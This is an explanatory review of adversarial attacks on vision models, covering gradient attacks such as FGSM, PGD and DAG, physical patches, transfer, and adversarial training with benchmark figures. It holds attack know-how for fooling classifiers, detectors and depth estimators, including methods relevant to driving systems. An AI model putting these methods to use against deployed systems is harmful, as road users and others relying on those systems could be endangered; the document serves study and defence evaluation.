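# Adversarial examples in computer vision: classification, detection, segmentation and depth estimation, and the few uses where they threaten safety or security

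## The four vision tasks and how an attack on them is posed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts this broad definition because it depends only on the fact that an attacker supplied the input. Much of the literature uses a narrower one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), a survey of the field's early years, reserves the term for a clean image that someone has altered to fool a model. The broad definition covers both a printed sticker on a lamp post and a photograph with noise too faint to notice.

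In 2004 researchers showed that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In 2013, it reports, two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. Researchers have since extended these attacks to nearly every task that vision models perform, but have demonstrated many of them only in research settings.

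### One photograph, four outputs

Imagine a photograph from behind a car's windscreen, with a road, a parked van, a cyclist and a stop sign in it.

An image classifier returns one label for the whole picture. It works best on an image with a single main subject, such as a crop around the stop sign. It is measured by accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly.

An object detector returns a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence. The usual measure of how closely a rectangle matches the true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the van fills a rectangle 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels would reduce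 it to 2,500 / 7,500, or 0.33. If the test requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the first rectangle counts as a correct detection, while the second counts as both a false alarm and a missed van.

Mean average precision (mAP) builds on that rule. For each class, one goes through the detector's boxes from most to least confident and tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) against recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision summarizes the resulting curve as one number, and mAP is the mean of that number over the classes. On MS-COCO, the most common detection dataset, the mean is also taken over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

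A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel with a class, such as road, pavement, van or sky. IoU is calculated on sets of pixels instead of rectangles. For the class "cyclist", it is the number of pixels labelled cyclist in both the model's output and the true map, divided by the number labelled cyclist in at least one of them. The mIoU is the mean over all classes, so every class has the same weight, however few pixels it fills.

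A monocular depth estimator assigns a distance to every pixel from a single image, without a second camera or a laser. The standard score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across all pixels. Errors of 1 metre and 3 metres at two pixels give √((1 + 9) / 2), or about 2.2 metres. This is slightly more than the plain average of 2 metres because squaring gives large errors extra weight. A lower score is better, so an attacker tries to raise it, but tries to lower the scores for the other three tasks.

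*DINOv3* (2025) gives an idea of normal scores on clean images. The model is a backbone, a large pretrained network that turns an image into features for small task-specific parts to use. With the backbone frozen and only a linear layer trained on top, it reached an mIoU of 81.1 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. In the same setup, its depth error was 2.346 metres on KITTI, a driving dataset, and 0.309 metres on the indoor scenes of NYUv2. Variants from its development labelled about 88% of images correctly on ImageNet, the standard test for classifiers.

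All of these metrics are averages over a test set. An attack that makes a detector miss one particular stop sign would barely lower the mAP, so experiments on single objects tend to report a success rate instead.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training a model means adjusting its parameters so that a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, goes down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image so that the loss goes up:

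maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

Here x is the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, f is the model, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. The change δ has one entry for each pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the most the attacker may change any pixel value, usually written as a fraction of 255 brightness levels. At ε = 8/255, a pixel with brightness 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pairs this maximisation with a minimisation, in which the defender chooses model parameters to make the maximum loss the attacker can cause as small as possible.

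The limit on each pixel comes from an argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A digital image with 8 bits per pixel already discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same answer when every change is smaller than that. In practice researchers allow larger changes and use the limit, ε, as a rough proxy for whether the image looks the same to a person. The proxy is rough because a photograph rotated by two degrees also looks the same, yet it exceeds the limit at thousands of pixels.

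The same paper contains the cheapest way to solve the problem approximately, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. Then the attacker keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

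This takes one backward pass through the network, the calculation that training repeats for every batch of images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method with ε = 0.25 to raise a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. People can still read the digits after changes of a quarter of the brightness range, because the originals are nearly pure black and white. On photographs, a far smaller ε is enough, because many tiny changes can all push the output the same way.

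A single step is quick rather than thorough. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the method was never meant to find the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed too far from its original value back to the edge of the budget. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that the gradient pushes upwards five times in a row stops at +8 levels, not +10. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself climbs.)

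Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck on poor solutions by starting it from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and from CIFAR-10, a dataset of thumbnail-sized photographs, so it is far from proof for street scenes. PGD has nevertheless remained the default test.

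The formula does not require f to return a single label. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) gives the version for outputs with a value at every pixel, which replaces L with the sum Σᵢ L(f(x)ᵢ, yᵢ) over all output positions i and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. For segmentation, each term is an ordinary classification loss. For depth estimation, each term measures the gap between the predicted and true distances. Against a detector, the attacker can use the detector's own training loss, which penalises both wrong labels and badly placed boxes.

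*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) used this generality to test 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors with PGD and closely related attacks. At a budget of 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed so completely that the results were useless for ranking them. The attacks on detectors were deliberately generic because the aim was to compare models, and an attack tailored to one detector might well do more damage. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a method for optimising a physical attack against models for two tasks at once, either detection and segmentation or detection and depth estimation, with a different loss for each task.

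An attacker who is content with any wrong answer makes an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong answer t and steps downhill towards it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two formulas side by side, and the difference comes to a minus sign and a change of label:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), t))

The target has the same form as the task's output. For the classifier it might be "speed limit" in place of "stop". For the segmentation model it is a complete map, perhaps one in which the cyclist's pixels are labelled "road", and for the depth estimator it could be the true map with the van 30 metres farther away. Every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, but the reverse isn't always true, so targeted attacks are harder. They also tend to matter more, since an untargeted attack may only make the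 classifier mistake one breed of dog for another.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attack with access to them is called a white-box attack. NIST calls this access a very strong assumption, but says the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. A black-box attack doesn't use the model's internals. If the attacker can submit images and read the confidence scores, they can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and seeing how the scores change. If the model returns only the final label, they can search along the boundary between two labels. Recent techniques of both kinds typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

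The other black-box method needs no queries. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes an adversarial example on it with a white-box method, and presents the result to the real target. An adversarial example is said to transfer if it also fools a model other than the one it was computed on, and usually only some examples do. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, one type of network misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed on that same type, and 40.9% of those computed on a larger network whose training had included adversarial examples.

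The access an attacker can realistically get varies a great deal by application. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed research on attacks against self-driving software and found that two thirds of the attacks assumed white-box access and only 9.3% were fully black-box.

### Patches, and attacks that survive a change of view

An attack with a budget of 8/255 requires the attacker to edit the pixels after the camera has recorded them, which often nobody outside the system can do. A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera or interferes with the lens. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is harder. Distance, angle and light all alter the pattern on its way to the model, and the lens and sensor distort it further. Cameras usually fail to capture faint noise spread across a whole image.

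Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the variation into the optimisation. Instead of maximising the target's probability for one fixed image, they maximised its average over a random collection of transformations:

maximise the average over t of log P(target | t(x′))

with a penalty for straying visibly from the original. Each t is one way in which the object might reach the classifier, with its own viewpoint, distance, lighting and camera noise. The method goes by the name of expectation over transformation. To test it they 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and took 100 photographs from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of them "rifle", the target they had drawn at random, and got only 2 right. A baseball with "espresso" as its target did less well, at 59. Prints without the pattern got the correct label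 every time. The averaging has a price, in that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible change.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to hide the change. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of the scene, which the attacker can alter without limit while leaving the rest untouched. They too averaged over transformations, and also over the patch's position and many background photographs, so that one pattern would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the patch lay beside the banana. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was far less effective, so the patch does not work only by looking like a toaster. On a commercial phone app it was not designed for, the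 printed patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the image.

They suggested that the patch works because classification accepts only one label as correct, even when an image contains several things, so a pattern that outcompetes everything else in the frame determines the label. If that is right, a patch should disrupt detectors and segmentation models less. They predicted that such a model would label the patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the image. Averaging over views is still standard practice. *Vision Transformers* (2025) applies it, with random changes of rotation, size, perspective and brightness, to patches against the transformer networks that many models now use as backbones.

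### From a fooled model to a failed system

All the results so far concern a model on its own. Shen and colleagues call this component-level testing, which measures, for example, how often a detector misses a stop sign in video frames. A system-level test runs the whole driving software in a loop with a real or simulated vehicle and checks whether the car drives past the stop line. An attack that succeeds in a component-level test may still fail in a system-level one. The detector may miss an object only while it is too far away to matter for braking, or the software that tracks objects from frame to frame may keep track of it through the frames where the detector misses it. Of the attacks and defences in their survey, 25.4% had some system-level test. For camera-based object detection, the component researchers had studied most, the figure was 7.4%.

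*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and defines a system-level failure as vehicle behaviour that departs from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. The search found 9,748 papers, of which the review kept 21. Many of the rest were removed by filters on venue and relevance, so the ratio does not estimate how often attacks fail. The paper also cites a study in which attacks that succeeded against the model did not always make the vehicle fail, largely because their designs had ignored the vehicle's physical properties, such as how hard it can brake and where its sensors are.

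A use of computer vision is safety-critical if a wrong output can injure or kill, whatever caused the error, and security-critical if someone gains by forcing a wrong output and can influence the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a filter that looks for illegal streams of a pay-per-view boxing match, which is clearly security-critical but not safety-critical. The pirate has full control of the video and profits when the filter fails, but nobody gets hurt. Pirates do attack such filters, by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. They can make such obvious changes because their viewers will put up with them.

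The reverse case might be a camera that halts an industrial press when a hand comes too close. If the camera fails to detect a hand, a worker could lose fingers. But it protects the people in front of it, few others can get near it, and glare or an unfamiliar glove is more likely than an attacker to cause an error. A car that reads road signs is clearly safety-critical, and anyone at the roadside can alter what its camera records, but it is much less clear whether anyone would gain by doing so.

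## Image classification: why small changes work and how far defences have come

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported one of that year's two discoveries of adversarial examples. The researchers took images that a network labelled correctly and used a standard numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choice. They altered photographs of different subjects until AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled every one "ostrich". To a person, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

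Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other architectures and networks trained on different examples, which made it hard to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one network. Random noise was far less effective. When noise made handwritten digits hard to read, networks still labelled about half of them correctly, but much smaller computed changes caused networks to mislabel every digit. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the space of all images, so rare that random sampling almost never hits one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to nearly every test image. Researchers first speculated that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks caused these pockets.

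### Many tiny pushes in the same direction

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. A colour photograph at the usual size for ImageNet classifiers has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, an attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight by 1/255, a single brightness level, and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.00004 on average, but together they raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model converts its score s to a probability with the usual formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), a rise from −3 to 2.9 takes the probability from 5% to 95%.

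Random changes of the same size largely cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n (here about 388), not n, so if all the weights have size 0.01, the typical shift is 388 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. That is nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's shift, which explains why networks can tolerate noise and still fail against an attacker.

In general the shift is εmn, for a budget ε, an average weight size m and n inputs. Designers build deep networks from nearly linear pieces because those are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method treats the whole network as if it were linear, and its success was the main evidence Goodfellow and colleagues offered that this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable.

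The linear account is too simple. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the straight line between an image and its adversarial example into segments on which the network is exactly linear. If the linear account were strictly true, both images would lie on the same segment. They lay on different ones, and the network switched between linear segments more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This refutes the strict version, but the network's output can still change steadily across many segments, so the effects of small pixel changes may still add up.

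A comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* also supports this. With a budget of 16/255, a single full-size step fooled a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 49.2% of 1,000 photographs. Ten small steps with the same total budget fooled it on 99.6%. On a linear model the two attacks would do equally well, because the gradient would be the same at every step.

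The linear account shows how much damage an attacker can do for a given set of weights, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that such patterns really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

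average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can predict the class accurately and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. For example, a coarse feature might average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while a fine feature averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The sign of the coarse feature gives the right class 84% of the time, while the sign of the fine feature is almost always right because its averages lie five standard deviations from zero. But an attacker who can shift either feature by 0.02 can move the fine feature's average from +0.01 to −0.01, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same shift lowers the coarse feature's accuracy by only about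 half a percentage point. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the fine feature.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image, they picked another class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and changed the label to match. For example, a picture of a dog with faint noise was now labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained model and 10% for guessing.

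One possible loophole is that the perturbation adds a weak trace of the new class's visible features. A second version of the experiment therefore assigned the new labels by a fixed rule instead of at random, such as labelling every dog "cat". A model that relied on the visible animal would then call every dog in the test set a cat. The model trained on these images still classified 43.7% of the test set correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

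This would also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar data will pick up many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features fools both. To test this, the researchers trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. When trained normally instead, the architectures that had learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

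The fragile-feature account is the best available explanation of why attacks transfer, but it doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a construction that doesn't use fragile features, and whose perturbations neither transfer nor teach a new model anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to calling fragile features "useful". It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and it concludes that they are not real features. I think the relabelling experiment survives this objection, because it only needs the features to predict labels.

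### Training against the attacker

If ordinary training rewards fragile features, one remedy is to change what training rewards. Adversarial training puts the attacker's maximisation inside the defender's minimisation:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters. For each batch of images, the defender runs an attack on the current model, usually PGD, and then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. Relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises this loss, so the model learns to rely on it less. A ten-step attack adds ten passes through the network to every update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

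Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training with their one-step attack, giving clean and attacked digits equal weight. The network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. The adversarially trained network's confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%.

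The method's greatest weakness is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The defender instead trains against the best attack available and hopes that no other is much better.

### Defences that met better attacks

Many other defences have looked strong because they disabled the attack used to test them, even though adversarial examples still existed. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD can't tell which way to change the image, and the defence appears perfect. But a tiny change to a pixel halfway between two levels can still shift its rounded value by a whole level. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step weren't there, or use an attack that queries the model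 and needs no gradients.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, retests published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes one that only queries the model. Its CIFAR-10 board for a budget of 8/255 includes many defences that failed. Four from 2019 and 2020, two of them published at leading conferences, label about 90% of clean images correctly but between 0% and 1.35% of attacked ones. A fifth defence keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output change abruptly. It scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% after the testers restarted the query-based attack 30 times.

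Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it, but more recent corrections have been smaller. The robust accuracy of one defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers included adversarial examples transferred from the model it was built on. MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in a network's features, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have ranked first on the leaderboard. An attack that bypassed the flattening reduced its score to 73.10%.

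### Robust accuracy in 2026

The highest CIFAR-10 figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026 and from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper whose model isn't on the leaderboard. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the leading RobustBench entry, and Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked four strong models on 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Every attack in the table is AutoAttack.

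| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
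| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

The best models therefore still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, even though the images are tiny and have only ten possible labels. The ImageNet results use half the perturbation budget, and the two Swin-L scores are too close to rank because a sample of 1,000 images gives an uncertainty of about ±1.5 points. The MeanSparse score may also be slightly too high, since a better attack lowered the same method's score on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading RobustBench entry reaches only 42.66% at 8/255.

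Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from more training data. The leading WideResNet used 300 million synthetic images on top of the 50,000 real ones. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of synthetic images used to train a smaller transformer. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% with 90% synthetic images. The team then reached its record by training a larger model for ten times as long.

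High robust accuracy doesn't mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, one labelling it a lion, say, and the other a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted them 85% to 87% of the time. The models' average had to be 50%, because the two always gave opposite answers and so exactly one agreed with any given person. The experiment does show that none of the four models was consistently the one that agreed. In a fairer test, 17 robust models that had played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

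### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what a normally trained model would score. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with normally trained ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on which normally trained models are used for comparison. The 30 robust ImageNet models average 73.12% on clean images, which is 17.9 points below the best normally trained model, CoCa (91.0%), and 8.5 points below normally trained models with the same architectures.

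The second figure is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, since the first also includes the advantages of a different and much stronger model. It may be a little low, because the ordinary models used their original training recipes instead of later, improved ones. The gap to matched architectures averages 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, but many of those matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9 and 14.0 points.

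Robust models have been losing less accuracy on clean images. Those built for ImageNet in 2019 averaged 62.56% on such images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' robust transformer is more accurate on clean images than the undefended WideResNet in the table, though it remains almost four points below the best ordinary model. Some loss would be expected if the fragile-feature account is right, since a robust model has to give up some information that helps on clean images. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some settings a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and ordinary training fails to find it.

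### Transfer between classifiers

All the robust accuracies above assume an attacker with full access to the model. An attacker without it depends on how well adversarial examples transfer, meaning how often those made on one model also fool another. Published claims about transfer have been hard to compare. Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. In most of the tests, they computed the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tried them on seven other undefended networks and five defences.

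The plain ten-step attack that fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% and the transformer ViT on 7.5%. The single-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 much less often, but it fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of images and ViT on 11.9%. Repeated steps evidently fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the source model.

Most later improvements try to prevent this overfitting. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised the success rate on ViT to 14.5%. Other methods average the gradient over shifted, resized or distorted copies of the image, as physical attacks average over viewpoints. The strongest method tested, OPS, combines transformations with random perturbations. It fooled ViT on 90.6% of images and had an average success rate of 91.2% across all thirteen targets, including the source model.

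These success rates don't contradict the robust accuracies in the table, because the attacks had four times the budget used by the ImageNet leaderboard. The rates also count every wrong label, including mistakes the model would have made on the clean image. That probably explains why even the plain attack "succeeds" on 39.7% of images against an adversarially trained network. OPS reaches 60.9% against the same network. Several methods published as improvements scored below the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

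Targeted attacks transfer much less well, even with 300 steps instead of ten. Among those that transform the image, the best averaged 56.6% success. It produced the chosen label on 41.5% of images for ViT, but on only 0.2% for the adversarially trained network. OPS reached 45.2% against that network but only 13.0% against ViT. An attacker who can't see the model and needs one particular wrong label therefore still has to guess what kind of network it is.

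## Object detection: attacking every candidate box at once

An attack on a classifier has to change only one label. A detector scores thousands of candidate boxes in a photograph, often with dozens on one object, and it still finds the object if one well-placed box keeps its correct label.

### How a two-stage detector chooses its boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a two-stage detector that attack researchers still use as a test case. Its backbone turns the image into a coarse grid of features, typically with about 2,400 positions. At each position, a small network evaluates nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 21,600 anchors per image.

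For every anchor the network outputs an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object at all, and four numbers that move and stretch the anchor to fit. Two of them set the horizontal position x and the width w, relative to the anchor's own xₐ and wₐ:

tₓ = (x − xₐ) / wₐ and t_w = log(w / wₐ)

If an anchor is 128 pixels wide and centred at x = 400, a position output of 0.25 and a width output of 0.2 give a box centred at x = 432 and about 156 pixels wide.

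Most of the resulting boxes are near-duplicates, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) prunes them. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with that one exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. About 300 boxes, called proposals, remain. The second stage gives each proposal a class and adjusts its edges, and a final round of NMS produces the detections that the user sees. One-stage detectors such as SSD, YOLO and FCOS skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes at every position.

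Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation that makes the second stage mislabel all 300 proposals for a street scene. The perturbation also changes the features that the first stage uses, so the first stage proposes different boxes, which the second stage may label correctly. Attacking every possible box would solve this but is impractical, because a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels contains almost nine billion boxes.

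### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It treats an image as a collection of targets t₁ to t_N, each of which the network classifies separately. The targets are proposals (candidate boxes) for a detector and pixels for a segmentation model.

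The attacker first gives each target a wrong label. DAG randomly reshuffles the classes once per image, so every box on a dog in a given photograph gets the same wrong label, such as "train". Overlapping boxes on the same dog then require compatible changes to the image.

Next comes a single loss that covers all the targets. If f_c(x, t) is the network's score for class c at target t, lₙ the correct label and l′ₙ the wrong one, the attacker minimises

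L = Σₙ [ f_lₙ(x, tₙ) − f_l′ₙ(x, tₙ) ]

A box that scores 8 for "dog" and 2 for "train" contributes 6 to the sum. The attacker can reduce this contribution by lowering the "dog" score or raising the "train" score.

At each step m, DAG ignores the targets that the network already gets wrong and adds up the gradients for the rest, the active set:

rₘ = Σ over active n of [ ∇ₓ f_l′ₙ(xₘ, tₙ) − ∇ₓ f_lₙ(xₘ, tₙ) ]

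A box leaves the active set as soon as any wrong class scores highest, even if it isn't the chosen class. The box returns if a later step restores the correct label. The set shrinks quickly, which reduces computation and concentrates the remaining steps on the boxes that are still classified correctly.

The attacker then rescales the summed gradient and adds it to the image:

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + (γ / max|rₘ|) · rₘ, with γ = 0.5

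Each DAG step changes the most affected pixel value by half a level on the 255-level brightness scale and all the others by less, whereas PGD changes them all equally. DAG also sets no limit on the total perturbation. It stops when the active set is empty or after a maximum number of steps, 150 for detection and 200 for segmentation. Fewer than 1% of images reached the maximum.

Whether the attack still works when the proposals change depends on which proposals it targets. Xie and colleagues raised the IoU threshold for NMS in the first stage from 0.70 to 0.90, so that NMS deleted fewer boxes, and the average number of proposals rose from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. For boxes 100 pixels wide, a threshold of 0.70 leaves boxes at least 18 pixels apart horizontally, while 0.90 allows them to be as close as 6 pixels. Any new proposal is then likely to lie within a few pixels of one that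 the attack has already caused to be misclassified, and it tends to be misclassified too. DAG targets only the proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a confidence above 0.1. Denser proposals made the attack slower to converge but more damaging.

### What it did to the networks of 2017

The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation networks, all on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes of everyday objects. ZF and VGG are two backbones of the period, and VGG is deeper. For the last column, Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image.

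| Network | Clean | Attacked | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZF, trained on VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZF, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |
| FCN-AlexNet (segmentation) | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
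| FCN-VGG (segmentation) | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |

A shuffled perturbation contains the same numbers as the original, so the damage must come from their arrangement rather than their size. More training data gave no protection. Both detectors trained on the larger set scored higher on clean images but lower on attacked ones than those trained on the smaller set.

The changes were extremely small. For the VGG detector trained on VOC 2007, the root mean square change per pixel, with the three colour channels combined, was 0.0015 of the brightness range, or about 0.4 of a level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the altered picture would erase most of the changes, though the largest would survive. The attack alters the numbers that enter the network, and the attacker must have the network's parameters. Nobody would choose these networks today, but DAG is still in use,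 and researchers testing a defence in 2026 included it among their attacks.

### Transfer depends on the backbone

DAG's perturbations transferred well between models that differed only in their training data. Perturbations from the ZF detector trained on VOC 2007 reduced the mAP of the ZF detector trained on both years from 61.07 to 22.15. In the opposite direction, mAP fell from 58.70 to 13.14. Even when the two training sets had no images in common, it fell from 56.03 to 25.40.

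The perturbations had little effect on detectors with a different backbone. The same ZF perturbations lowered the VGG detector's score only from 69.14 to 66.01, and that of R-FCN, a newer detector with a 101-layer ResNet, from 78.06 to 75.87. In segmentation, perturbations made for FCN-VGG reduced another VGG-based network, DeepLab, from 70.72 to 45.16 mIoU, but a DeepLab with a ResNet backbone only from 76.11 to 73.98.

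Xie and colleagues also tested whether perturbations transfer between detection and segmentation, using 687 images with labels for both. Perturbations computed on the segmentation network FCN-VGG lowered the VGG detector from 68.88 to 56.33 mAP, and those computed on the detector lowered FCN-VGG from 54.87 to 43.06 mIoU. Sharing a backbone therefore mattered more than sharing a task, and later researchers exploited this to attack several tasks at once. Still, these drops of about 12 points are a small fraction of the drops in the networks the perturbations were computed on.

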